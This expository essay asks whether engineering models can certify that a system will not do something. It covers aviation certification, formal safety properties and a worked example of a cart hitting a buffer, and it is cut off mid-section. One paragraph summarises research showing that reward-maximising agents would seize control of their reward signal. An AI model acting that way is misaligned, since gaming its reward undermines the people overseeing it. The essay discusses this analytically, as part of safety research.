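# Whether predictive engineering design can certify what a system will not do

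## What certifying a system involves

Certification is the process in which an independent body checks a system against a set of rules and, if the system complies, issues a document confirming this. Regulators demand some form of it where a failure could kill people, as with airliners, railway signalling, nuclear shutdown systems and some medical devices. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes certification from regulations and standards. It defines regulations as the rules and laws by which an authority tries to ensure safe design and operation, and standards as documents, usually from a panel of experts, that give guidance on proving compliance. It classes certification as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. The certifying body has to decide on the evidence available at the time, and its decision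 can turn out to be wrong.

### The aircraft type certificate

Civil aviation is the usual example, partly because its certificates have mostly proved reliable. Before a new model of airliner can enter service, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which covers the design rather than any individual aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued them since 2003 for the European Union and some other European countries.

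EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes a four-step process. First, the manufacturer presents the design, which EASA judges against the safety rules in force on the date of application. The manufacturer then proposes a programme that sets out how it will show that the aircraft meets each rule. Third, it demonstrates compliance through analysis, simulation, flight tests and ground tests, such as firing birds at the structure. This step takes the longest. EASA allows five years for a large aircraft project and may extend that period. Finally, if EASA is satisfied with the evidence, it closes the investigation and issues the certificate.

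American law is more explicit about what the regulator must conclude. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), an applicant submits the type design (drawings, specifications, materials, and manufacturing processes) with test reports and computations. The FAA must then find that the design meets the applicable requirements, or that other factors provide equivalent safety where it does not. It must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. This last finding concerns the absence of something, so no one can establish it by identifying a particular part.

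A type certificate alone does not permit an aircraft to fly. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, according to the textbook *Airworthiness*. The type certificate gives its holder the right to obtain those individual certificates and approval to produce the aircraft and its spare parts. It includes operating limitations, and the approval covers only use within them. The type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date.

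Holloway and Johnson argue in *Reducing Our Ignorance* that a system on which lives depend should be safe, and that its designers, operators and regulators should know that it is. They take "safe" to mean acceptably free from accidents in practice, since no one can call a system absolutely free of them until it has left service, and "know" to mean having the required level of confidence. Certification is mainly about the second requirement. An aircraft could be perfectly safe and still not deserve a certificate if nobody had good grounds for believing it was safe.

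### The working vocabulary

Most of the terms that engineers use here come from one chain of reasoning, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) lay out for computer-based systems in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. The chain starts with a *hazard*, a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as fire in a cargo hold. Designers first try to eliminate the hazard by removing fuel and sources of ignition. If they can't, they add a suppression system and then consider the new hazards it creates, since it can fail too.

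A *requirement* states what the system must bring about in the world, for example that a fire in the hold goes out before it damages the structure. A *specification* states how the system will behave to achieve that, for example that the detector reacts to a given density of smoke and releases a given quantity of extinguishing gas. *Validation* means showing that meeting the requirements would make the system safe in its surroundings. *Verification* means showing that the specification satisfies the requirements and that the finished product satisfies the specification.

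Verification can in principle be exact, because it compares one description with another, or a product with its description. Validation rests on assumptions about the world, so it can't be exact, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider those assumptions often the most difficult and error-prone part of the whole process. For example, a flawlessly verified fire suppression system will still fail to put out cargo fires if they burn hotter than assumed.

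Verification must also show that the parts of a product that no requirement called for do no unacceptable harm, which Bloomfield and Rushby call *innocuity*. A system can meet all its requirements and still do other things. For example, a programmer who needs a sine function may install a whole mathematical library, and the rest of the library then becomes part of the product.

*Operating conditions* are the inputs, loads and surroundings for which a claim about a system should hold. For airliner equipment, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on one acceptable way to comply with the rules, includes the normal flight envelope in the aircraft's manual and any changes to it from emergency procedures. It also includes turbulence, lightning, rain and radio-frequency fields outside the aircraft, and vibration, heat and leaking fluids inside it. Applicants need to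 consider outside conditions only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent have established, so they don't have to show what the equipment does in worse ones.

The FAA uses *failure* to mean an event in which a part stops working as intended or does something it should not. A *fault* is a defect that can cause a failure, such as a hairline crack or a mistake in a formula, though it can be present in a system for years without causing one. The *failure rate* is the number of failures per unit of time, usually per hour of operation.

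Outsiders must be able to inspect all this reasoning. An *assurance case* sets it out as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety. Its top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on observations, measurements or analyses. Rushby's *Computer Science meets Philosophy* gives the example of a claim that some software is correct, with a set of test results as evidence. The results are weak evidence on their own. The case must also explain how the testers chose the tests and how much the tests covered, and include records confirming that the software in service is the version they tested.

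### One in a billion flight hours

The more harm a failure would do, the rarer the FAA requires it to be. The agency defines a failure condition as the effect on the aircraft or the people, whatever combination of failures and errors causes it. A condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", which means it is not anticipated during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less. For hazardous conditions, which might seriously injure or kill a few people, the corresponding figure is one in ten million.

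The step from the words to the number is short. The average probability per flight hour is the number of times the condition will occur over the life of the whole fleet, as predicted by analysis, divided by the hours the fleet will fly:

p = N / T

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a modern airliner type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights over its life, each lasting about 90 minutes. At the upper end, T is roughly 1.5 billion hours, so p has to be around 10⁻⁹ to keep N below one.

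The FAA's circular also records a rougher origin for the figure. In the 1960s, the British regulators certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's own systems, so they set the limit for all such causes together at one per ten million hours. Because adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, they assumed, without counting, that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the values have not changed since Concorde.

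The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA says it should not be read as a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the target is also not enough for certification. As a rule, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, and a favourable calculation is not sufficient where experience indicates that the condition can occur.

Nobody flies a billion hours to find out. The American rules ask for at least 150 hours of flight testing for reliability and proper functioning, or 300 if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type new to certified aircraft, and no feasible amount of testing would reach the target anyway. Engineers get to 10⁻⁹ by arithmetic on the design. In one example from the FAA's circular, catastrophe needs two parts to fail together. The first fails once in ten million hours, so on a flight of two and a half hours the chance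 is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second fails four times in a million hours, but silently, and it may go 1,000 hours before anyone would notice, so the chance that it has already failed is as high as 4 × 10⁻³. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product, 10⁻⁹ per flight. (The FAA rejects this combination all the same, because the hidden failure is likelier than the one in a thousand that it allows.)

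No one has ever seen those two parts fail together. The number comes from knowing how the parts connect, how often each one fails, and that neither failure causes the other. It covers only parts that break, so for design mistakes the FAA relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process of finding and correcting errors that is more rigorous when the consequences could be worse.

### Two ways of knowing a machine

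That calculation is a small example of *predictive design*, which means deriving how a system will behave from a model of its parts, structure and surroundings before anyone uses it. The other way to learn what a machine does is to run it and watch.

In *Modeling in Engineering and Science*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, Edward A. Lee describes moving from the first to the second. Lee is an engineer who has worked on computer-controlled machinery since 1978. An early job was to program an Intel 8080 chip to open and close the valves that drove robots in a hospital laboratory. The robots moved blood samples along a line of test equipment. Each instruction took a known number of ticks of the chip's clock, between four and eleven, so Lee could time the valves by counting instructions and adding ones that did nothing. The program defined the correct behaviour, so if the chip overheated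 and missed an instruction, the chip was faulty.

On a modern processor that style of work is difficult and perhaps impossible. The time a program takes depends on the memory, the operating system and whatever else is running, and it varies from one run to the next. People designed every part of the processor but not its timing, so the engineer has to study the hardware and build a model of how long things take. If two actions then happen in the wrong order (Lee's example is an aircraft door that opens before the crew's command to disarm the escape slide has taken effect), the model was wrong. Lee compares the engineer to a scientist studying a gas, who would not blame the gas for departing from Boyle's law.

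Certification has always used both kinds of knowledge. Running a simple device may be enough, since engineers can try everything it can do. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because no one can determine all the states of the system and of the systems connected to it, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Certifying such a system relies mainly on derivation. Bloomfield and Rushby say the central tenet of the classical approach is a "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Engineers then use tests to catch mistakes in that understanding.

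### Systems that learn and systems that decide

Autonomous systems and learned components, which often appear together, have upset this division of labour. Fisher and colleagues define an *autonomous system* as one that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. Autonomy comes in degrees, from a car that assists its driver to one that needs no driver. An autonomous system's decisions can be easy to understand, as when a thermostat turns on the heating. A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a designer.

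*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studies a good example of the latter. The paper's neural network takes a camera image from an aircraft on approach and marks the corners of the runway, from which other software can calculate the aircraft's position. Errors of more than two pixels may make that position wrong by hundreds of metres. Training adjusted the network's internal numbers, or weights, until its answers fitted a large collection of labelled images, without anyone writing a rule for what a runway corner looks like in haze or at dusk.

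The developers of such a component can read all its weights, and its workings need not involve chance. FAA (2024) slides describe the algorithms produced by completed training as deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. But developers lack an account of why those weights produce the right answer, and when they would not. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* points out that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design. Such explanations do not readily extend to a system that learned its task. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the behaviour of these systems is "developed experimentally". Developers train a network, measure how it does on examples held back from training, change something and train it again. Valentin and colleagues observe that the assurance of a neural network often amounts to that same measurement.

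The FAA also separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting in service. Learning AI fits a type certificate even less well, because the certificate covers a fixed design. Autonomy adds another difficulty because it removes the person who might have noticed a problem.

Regulators have not settled how to certify systems that use machine learning. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient for certifying machine learning at every level of criticality. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, were still developing their joint standard for learned components as of November, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work.

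Anyone who certifies a pilotless aircraft or a self-driving car must therefore still decide whether anything about the system makes it unsafe, but must rely largely on watching it run. This raises doubts about whether deriving behaviour from a design can certify that something will not happen, even for the machines best suited to that method. It also raises doubts about whether experiment can replace derivation where no one can derive the behaviour.

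## What it means to claim that a system will not do something

The finding that no feature of an aircraft makes it unsafe is an *absence claim*: a claim that a system will not show a stated behaviour, under stated conditions, for a stated time. In full, it has this form:

for every input x in X, every surrounding e in E and every time t up to T, behaviour B does not occur.

X and E are the operating conditions, T is a period such as the system's service life, and B is whatever the claim rules out. If one of these is vague, people can disagree about whether the claim is true even when they agree on all the facts. For example, "This lift will not move with its doors open" leaves unclear whether the lift must hold still in an earthquake. B is also unclear, because a lift car may sink by a centimetre when passengers step in, and the claim doesn't specify whether that counts as moving. The sociologist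 Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, makes the same point about reliability. He calls it a "negative" property because it is defined as the absence of failure. Unlike mass or density, it depends on the circumstances in which people expect a system to work and on what they count as failure.

Because the claim begins with "for every", a single counterexample refutes it, while a passed test settles only one case. Dijkstra (1970) gives an example in *Notes on Structured Programming*. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers, which allowed 2⁵⁴ different multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. Each took only tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

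The remark has exceptions. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a programmer can try every input if there are few enough, and that even partial testing shows the tested inputs are free of bugs. But both exceptions assume that the same input always produces the same result. It often doesn't when several processes run at once, because their steps can occur in an enormous number of different orders. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) warned that such programs will probably fail occasionally and mysteriously unless someone has proved them correct.

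Dijkstra's limit applies to a machine that the tester treats as a black box. His solution, described in the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, was to study the mechanism's structure until one could argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. He thought this could eventually reduce the number of tests that software needs to zero, but admitted that the reasoning often becomes so long that bugs survive it.

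### Four claims about one lift

People use "it won't do that" for at least four different claims. One is that the system *cannot* do it. Suppose a lift's motor gets its current through contacts that only closed doors hold together. Open doors break the circuit, so the motor cannot move the lift, whatever the control program does. This claim covers every possible sequence of events within the operating conditions, including those that will never happen. But it is only about movement under the motor's power, so the car could still slide if its brake slipped.

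"It *will not* move" is a prediction about this lift's actual future, and it can come true by luck. A lift without the door contacts might have a faulty program that starts the motor with the doors open if someone presses three buttons within the same hundredth of a second. If nobody ever does, the lift will not move with its doors open, although it could have. Dijkstra's multiplier would likewise perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, and a fault in any of the others would have harmed no one. But nobody could tell in advance which multiplications it would have to perform, so its users needed all of them to be right. Engineers often have to establish "cannot", even though "will not" is all that anyone needs, because they can't tell in advance which situations a system will meet.

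The door contacts might also weld together. An engineer who estimates how often that happens can claim only that the lift *very probably will not* move. The FAA's "extremely improbable" is a claim of this kind. A single failure would not strictly contradict it, but an accident early in an aircraft's life would make a rate of one in a billion hours hard to believe. Confidence in the estimate also matters. Downer remarks that it makes little sense for nuclear experts to be "modestly" sure that a meltdown is extraordinarily unlikely. If the calculation has a one in ten chance of resting on a mistake, its tiny result is no longer a good guide to the risk.

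Finally, the building's manager may report that the lift *has not been seen to* move with its doors open. This describes only the part of the past that somebody watched. The lift could have moved with its doors open while the building was empty, and its record would still be clean. Statisticians can calculate how strongly such a record supports a claim about probability, but none of the other three claims follows from it.

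### Safety, liveness and secrets

Lamport's paper introduced a distinction that computer scientists still use. A *safety property* is a claim that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* is a claim that something must happen. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first process never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one, so the number of messages n in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. A liveness property for the same program might be that every message eventually arrives. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve harm, so serving requests in the order they arrive is also a safety property.

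Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a system as an endless sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. Write σ for a run and σ[i] for its first i states. Then P is a safety property if:

whenever σ is not in P, there is some i such that σ[i] followed by any continuation at all is not in P.

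A run violates a safety property at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property is one that a run can still satisfy after any finite beginning. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in their sense of the term, is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

Some sentences that look like absence claims are liveness properties, such as "The lift will not leave a passenger waiting for ever." However long a passenger has waited, the car may still come, so no finite observation can refute the claim. An engineer can avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "No call goes unanswered for more than five minutes" is a safety property, because the lift breaks it once a call has waited longer than that. The stated time in an absence claim likewise allows a finite observation to refute it.

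The newsletter Computer Things states that a system satisfies all its safety properties if it does nothing. This is a useful warning, but it holds only where doing nothing is harmless. A lift that never moves will never move with its doors open, but an aircraft that does nothing violates the safety property "the engines will not stop in flight".

Other absences do not fit this scheme because they are not properties of a single run. The most important is the absence of leaks. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. If a programmer narrows the design so that it always outputs the secret bit, every run of the new system was already a possible run of the old one, yet the new system reveals the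 secret. Someone who sees it print a 1 can't detect the leak from that run alone and would have to compare it with what the system prints when the secret is 0.

Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by all of its runs. Removing some of a system's possible runs never makes a true absence claim about single runs false, but it can make a true claim about secrecy false, as it did here.

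Refutation also becomes harder. Some secrecy rules require that runs which look alike to an ordinary user at the start continue to look alike, and two runs are enough to refute such a rule. Another rule requires that for any two runs, A and B, the system can also produce a run with A's secret inputs and B's public events. Refuting that rule requires showing that, for some A and B, no such run can occur, which is itself an absence claim.

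The same difficulty arises outside computer security. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes robustness among the requirements that nobody can judge from individual runs. For the runway-detecting network that Valentin and colleagues studied, an engineer might want to claim that a slight change in the camera image will not move the detected corners far. That claim is about pairs of images, so testing one image at a time does not address it, even if the network gets every image right.

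### Forbidding and permitting

Engineers can exclude behaviour by listing what is forbidden or by listing the only things that are permitted. Clarkson and Schneider give an example of each. The rule "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" forbids one pattern and permits everything else. Under access control, a table records which operations each user may perform on each file, and the system refuses any others. In a later retrospective, Lamport describes safety the second way, as an assertion of what the program is allowed to do.

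A list of permitted behaviours and a list of forbidden ones are mathematically interchangeable, because whatever is not permitted is forbidden. In practice, a behaviour that nobody thought of is allowed if the system blocks only what is on the forbidden list, but blocked if it allows only what is on the permitted list. For example, if a system allows only the file access listed in a table, someone who invents a new way to misuse a file still needs an entry in that table.

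This is a strong reason to prefer lists of what is permitted, but such a list can exclude only behaviour that its model represents. The access table covers operations that the computer recognises as requests, so it does not restrict what an intruder might learn from the machine's power consumption. Likewise, a list of permitted lift movements, written in terms of door positions and motor commands, does not rule out a fraying cable. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) points out that its guarantees apply to the model and not the actual system.

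Permitted lists also exclude good behaviour that nobody thought of. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that drives briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. The entries in a forbidden list can conflict with each other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found an example in Singapore's official driving handbooks, one of which advises drivers to leave a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, while another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. A self-driving car behind a badly parked vehicle in a narrow lane may be unable to pass without breaking one of these rules. It could keep both by waiting indefinitely, so the rules conflict only if the car is also required to reach its destination, which is a liveness property.

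### Looking for functions nobody asked for

In aviation, the innocuity requirement covers behaviour outside the specification. Its wording comes from the Overarching Properties, three properties meant to be sufficient for approving a product for use on an aircraft. They grew out of a workshop the FAA sponsored in 2015. Holloway (2019) explains them in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, but notes that his document is not official guidance and that nobody has conclusively shown the three to be sufficient.

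*Intent* means that the written record of what the product should do matches what the people concerned need. *Correctness* means that the product does what the record describes. *Innocuity* means that any part of the product that the record does not require "has no unacceptable impact". Holloway defines an unacceptable impact as one that compromises the safety assessment, in which engineers identify what could go wrong and how serious it would be. In practice, engineers check the extra parts against a list of known dangers, so they may miss a danger that is not on the list. Correctness has a similar limit because it applies under "foreseeable operating conditions", which Holloway's document defines as all the *known* normal and abnormal ones.

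To look for unintended functions in software, aviation developers use *structural coverage analysis*. They write tests from the requirements, run them and record which parts of the program the tests reached. An FAA report on the method describes it as a measure of how complete those tests are, which also helps to show the absence of unintended functions. Any code that no test reached needs an explanation. NASA's software handbook gives four:

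- The code does something essential, but nobody wrote the requirement for it.
- The requirement exists, but nobody wrote the test.
- The code has no purpose and traces to no requirement.
- The developers deliberately deactivated the code.

Checking which code the tests reach works well for finding forgotten code, but it can't show that the code they did reach has no further effects with other inputs. It would reveal even less about a typical neural network for images. The network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so one test would run all of the code, and no individual weight traces to a requirement.

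Unwanted behaviour can also come entirely from parts that somebody asked for. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving vehicle with three sensible functions. One planned the vehicle's path, another braked hard if the vehicle strayed from that path and came too close to an obstacle, and the third limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the slow steering carried the vehicle off its path and towards the barrier, so it braked. Braking tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of a junction. Because the design required every part involved, checking for innocuity, as Holloway words it, would not have revealed the problem. Engineers would have had to check intent and correctness for the whole vehicle to find it.

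Showing that a component is harmless can still be easier than showing that it works. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* cites a study of a neural network that monitored the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The assessors could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data did not fully represent real use, but they established innocuity. This is possible if, for instance, nothing dangerous depends on the component's output.

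### Predicting what people could build

Some predictions about machines that don't exist yet have been very successful, which might suggest that we can also make reliable claims about what a system will not do. K. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, used the term *exploratory engineering* for the study of what known physical law would allow people to build with better tools. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM, cites a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics would allow all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica to be written on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than that. Spaceflight theorists also worked out the implications of physical law before anyone launched a spacecraft.

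But these predictions have a different logical form. The exploratory engineer only has to claim that *there is* a design that works, and can choose which one. If nobody understands how a material behaves near its breaking point, the engineer can use three times as much of it and stay well away from that point. Fourmilab's review of a book by Drexler describes the method as combining known physics with conservative engineering principles. An absence claim has to cover whatever conditions the users and the weather produce, and B may occur in conditions that nobody understands and that an exploratory engineer could design around.

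Even the easier claim, that some design will work, can be wrong. According to doc.surf's *Exploratory engineering*, proponents argue that a device can be built in so many ways that at least one must be free of critical flaws. This doesn't follow if all the designs share a flaw. The article mentions the space elevator, which may be impossible in any version because of limits on the strength of materials.

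The Communications of the ACM article extends the approach to hazards. It describes 2011 work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who analysed mathematical models of agents that maximise a reward signal and showed that several kinds would take control of the signal instead of earning the reward as intended. This warning required only some examples of agents that behave badly. Bill Hibbard's 2012 result, that an agent can avoid the problem, is closer to a claim that a system will not do something. For the result to hold, the agent must know something about its environment in advance and pursue a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) instead of a reward, and that function must refer to the agent's own model of the world.

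### Whether a list of prohibitions is enough

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe to the Sun's corona. He says his colleagues knew exactly what each part should do, such as deliver a measurement every so many milliseconds with no more than a certain amount of noise. He contrasts this with an AI system that could found and run an innovative company by itself for years. Nobody could write such a specification for that system, because much of its value would come from doing things no one had thought of. For example, when Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist yet.

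Byrnes says nobody knows how to engineer a system to meet the requirement "don't break the law", although he thinks people should work on it. So in his view, engineers can't avoid the difficulty of specifying what such a system should do by specifying only what it must not do.

He is right about this example, partly because B has no usable definition. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that checking tools could use, and standards are usually more precise than laws. They also note that an assessor may need to know why a system acted. A car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit, or because speeding looks like the only way to avoid an accident. German law at the time did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations, but another country's law might. Whether an action belongs to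 B can therefore depend on the system's reasons and location.

Narrower prohibitions work much better. "The motor will not run while the doors are open" and "the car will not exceed 30 kilometres per hour" are purely negative specifications, and engineers can build to them because the forbidden behaviour is defined by quantities already in the design. The proposal is sound for systems whose dangers all have this form.

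Even with a better definition of B, the AI company founder would still have to establish the rest of the claim. The prohibition has to hold for every input and environment in the stated range, and nobody can state that range for a system meant to enter situations no one has imagined. Byrnes suspects that a workable specification would concern the system's motivation or disposition more than its individual actions, and he thinks researchers are nowhere near having one. A list of prohibitions can be much shorter than a full description of what a system should do, but to show that the system will comply with even one of them, engineers need to know how it produces its behaviour.

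## The argument from complete knowledge of a design

Engineers who know how a machine produces its behaviour can sometimes rule out a particular behaviour without running the machine at all. Their argument has five premises:

1. The engineers have listed every part of the system and every state it can be in.
2. They know the rules that take the system from one state to the next.
3. The operating conditions have known bounds.
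4. The model can express the behaviour in question.
5. The thing that people build and use matches the model.

Let R be the set of states that the model can reach from its starting state, under any input and surroundings within the bounds. Let B be the set of states that count as the forbidden behaviour. The engineers then have to show that

R ∩ B = ∅,

which means that no state belongs to both sets. If the premises are true and the engineers have worked out R correctly, the system will not show the behaviour.

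To claim that a system will not behave in a given way, we need a *complete characterisation*, which is enough knowledge of its parts, states, rules and surroundings to settle whether that behaviour can occur. This is less than the "correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system" that safety analysis depends on according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies. Nobody has that much knowledge of anything.

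The model must include everything the machine can do, but it may also include things the machine never does. An engineer who knows a motor's top speed, but not how fast it will run, can include every speed up to that limit. If B is absent even from this enlarged R, the machine cannot do B.

### A cart and a buffer

Suppose a driverless cart carries goods along a track in a warehouse, and a buffer stands at the end of the track. The claim is that the cart will not go past the buffer. The loaded cart has a mass of at most 400 kg and cannot exceed 1.5 metres per second, so its energy of motion is at most

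E = ½mv² = ½ × 400 × 1.5² = 450 joules.

The buffer is rated for 2,000 joules, more than four times the cart's kinetic energy at full speed. It will stop the cart even if the software ignores every sensor and drives into the buffer at that speed, so the engineers don't need to read the program.

The calculation works only if something other than the software keeps the cart below 1.5 metres per second, such as a motor and gears that cannot turn the wheels any faster. If the program enforces the limit, the calculation assumes that the program works. The motor may also keep pushing while the buffer compresses. If it pushes with 300 newtons over 10 centimetres, it adds 30 joules, which brings the total to 480 joules.

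Now suppose the warehouse switches to an 800 kg cart with a top speed of 2.5 metres per second. At top speed it carries ½ × 800 × 2.5² = 2,500 joules, which is more than the buffer's rating, so the claim fails. The new cart's software might always brake in time, but the engineers can no longer rule out the cart going past the buffer without knowing something about that software.

Either change alone would have been acceptable. The heavier cart carries 900 joules at the old speed, and the faster cart carries 1,250 joules at the old mass. If one engineer approved the extra mass and another the extra speed, each checking against the original design, both calculations would be correct and the cart could still break through.

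### When a premise is false

The conclusion can be wrong even when the arithmetic for the original cart is right. If someone couples a loaded trailer to the cart, for example, the sum omits the trailer's energy because the trailer was never on the list of parts. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes how engineers traditionally assured electronic systems by working out how each component could fail and then tracing how its faults would spread through the rest. Engineers can't use this method to trace a fault through a component that isn't on their list.

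Engineers may also list every part and be wrong about how the parts behave. Steel bolts that survive one impact may crack after thousands, because metal fatigues under loads far smaller than would break it immediately. A claim that holds "whatever the software does" therefore has to cover repeated impacts, since the software could trigger an impact on the buffer every few seconds all night. Makers of industrial shock absorbers often state a limit on energy per hour as well as per impact for this reason.

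The sum also assumes a level floor. If the track slopes down towards the buffer, gravity adds energy. The buffer can absorb another 1,550 joules, which a freely rolling 400 kg cart gains in a drop of about 40 centimetres. Anyone can measure the slope of a warehouse floor, but some operating conditions have no such bounds. Rueß and Burton use the term *open context* for surroundings that nobody can specify well enough to say what the system should do in every case. The National Academies point out that a system in an open world will meet new kinds of objects even within its intended operating conditions. For example, a self-driving car restricted to motorways, in daylight and good weather, may still encounter an unfamiliar object that has fallen off a lorry.

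Even a correct model may be unable to represent the behaviour that people care about. The cart's model contains mass, speed and energy but not hands, so it cannot show whether the cart will crush someone's hand against the buffer while stopping exactly as predicted. To rule that out, engineers would have to restate the claim in terms of gaps and forces and add those to the model. For a camera-based system, they may not know how to restate it. The National Academies note that it is unclear how to specify, for a large vision network, that an image contains a car. Until someone can do so, engineers cannot express the claim "this network will not miss a car" in a model of the network.

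Finally, the builders may fix a good buffer to a weak wall, so that the real system does not match the model. No model matches in every detail. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that models are useful partly because they leave things out, and that they need only be "true enough" for their purpose. For an absence claim, the direction of the resulting error matters. Leaving friction out of the cart's model overstates the energy that reaches the buffer, so the claim remains safe, but leaving out a downward slope understates that energy and could make the claim false. Engineers therefore have to show that nothing the model omits could bring about the forbidden behaviour, but not that the model is accurate in general.

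### Ways to rule a behaviour out

The cart's buffer relies on the conservation of energy. Conservation laws are powerful here because they hold whatever the mechanism. The same calculation applies whether a faulty program, a malicious one or a careless human drives the cart. Similarly, a sealed tank that contains 50 litres of acid cannot leak 60, whichever valve fails. But engineers have to account for everything that could add to the total.

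A mechanical stop makes some states unreachable. A steel pin that blocks a robot arm at 90 degrees rules out every larger angle, as long as the pin can withstand the greatest force the arm can apply. The pin does not limit how fast the arm swings within the permitted range. The lift's door contacts in the earlier example apply the same idea electrically.

Engineers can also list every state if there are few enough. Suppose a lift's doors can be open, closing or closed, its motor can be off, driving up or driving down, and its brake can be on or off, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. In eight of them, the motor runs while the doors are not fully closed. An engineer can draw all 18, add an arrow for every step the controller can take, and check that no path from the starting state leads to any of the eight. But each additional on/off switch doubles the number of combinations, and 30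 switches alone have more than a billion. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically what such a system will not do without checking every state.

Simplicity makes all of these methods more practical. Bloomfield and Rushby describe what they call *partitioning*, in which designers separate the parts that deal with hazards from the parts that provide general functions, and protect the critical parts from interference by the rest. This lets engineers concentrate on a small part of a large system, but they must show that the separation holds. Bloomfield and Rushby rank the mechanisms that enforce this separation in computers among the hardest engineering challenges in computer science, and warn designers not to invent their own.

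Replacing software with hardware does not necessarily make a system simpler. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, compare a software thermostat with one that uses a strip of two metals, which bends as it warms. The metal strip is simpler, but for a complicated enough task, a pure hardware version may be just as hard to validate. They add that building in hardware can discourage complexity, but the resulting system does less. In practice, designers tended to use the flexibility of software to add functions.

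Another approach is to make only small changes to a trusted design. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti distinguished normal design from radical design. In *normal design*, engineers know from the outset how the device works and how its parts are usually arranged, and they have good reason to expect that a new version will do its job. In *radical design*, they may not know how the parts should be arranged, or even quite how the device will work, and they have no such reason for confidence.

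Normal design supports the premises in a way that calculation cannot. If thousands of similar steel beams have stood for decades, the usual model of a beam probably isn't missing an important part or rule. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers often use software to build radically new systems, which gain little from knowledge of earlier successes. But even a familiar design can be extended beyond the range where its record is strong evidence. The 800 kg cart looks like a bigger version of the old one, but anyone who trusted it for that reason would have been wrong about the buffer.

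### Why safety margins need continuity

A safety margin is the difference between what a part can withstand and what engineers expect it to face. It protects against small errors in the premises. If workers overload the 400 kg cart by a fifth, it carries 540 joules at full speed, which is still well below what the buffer can absorb.

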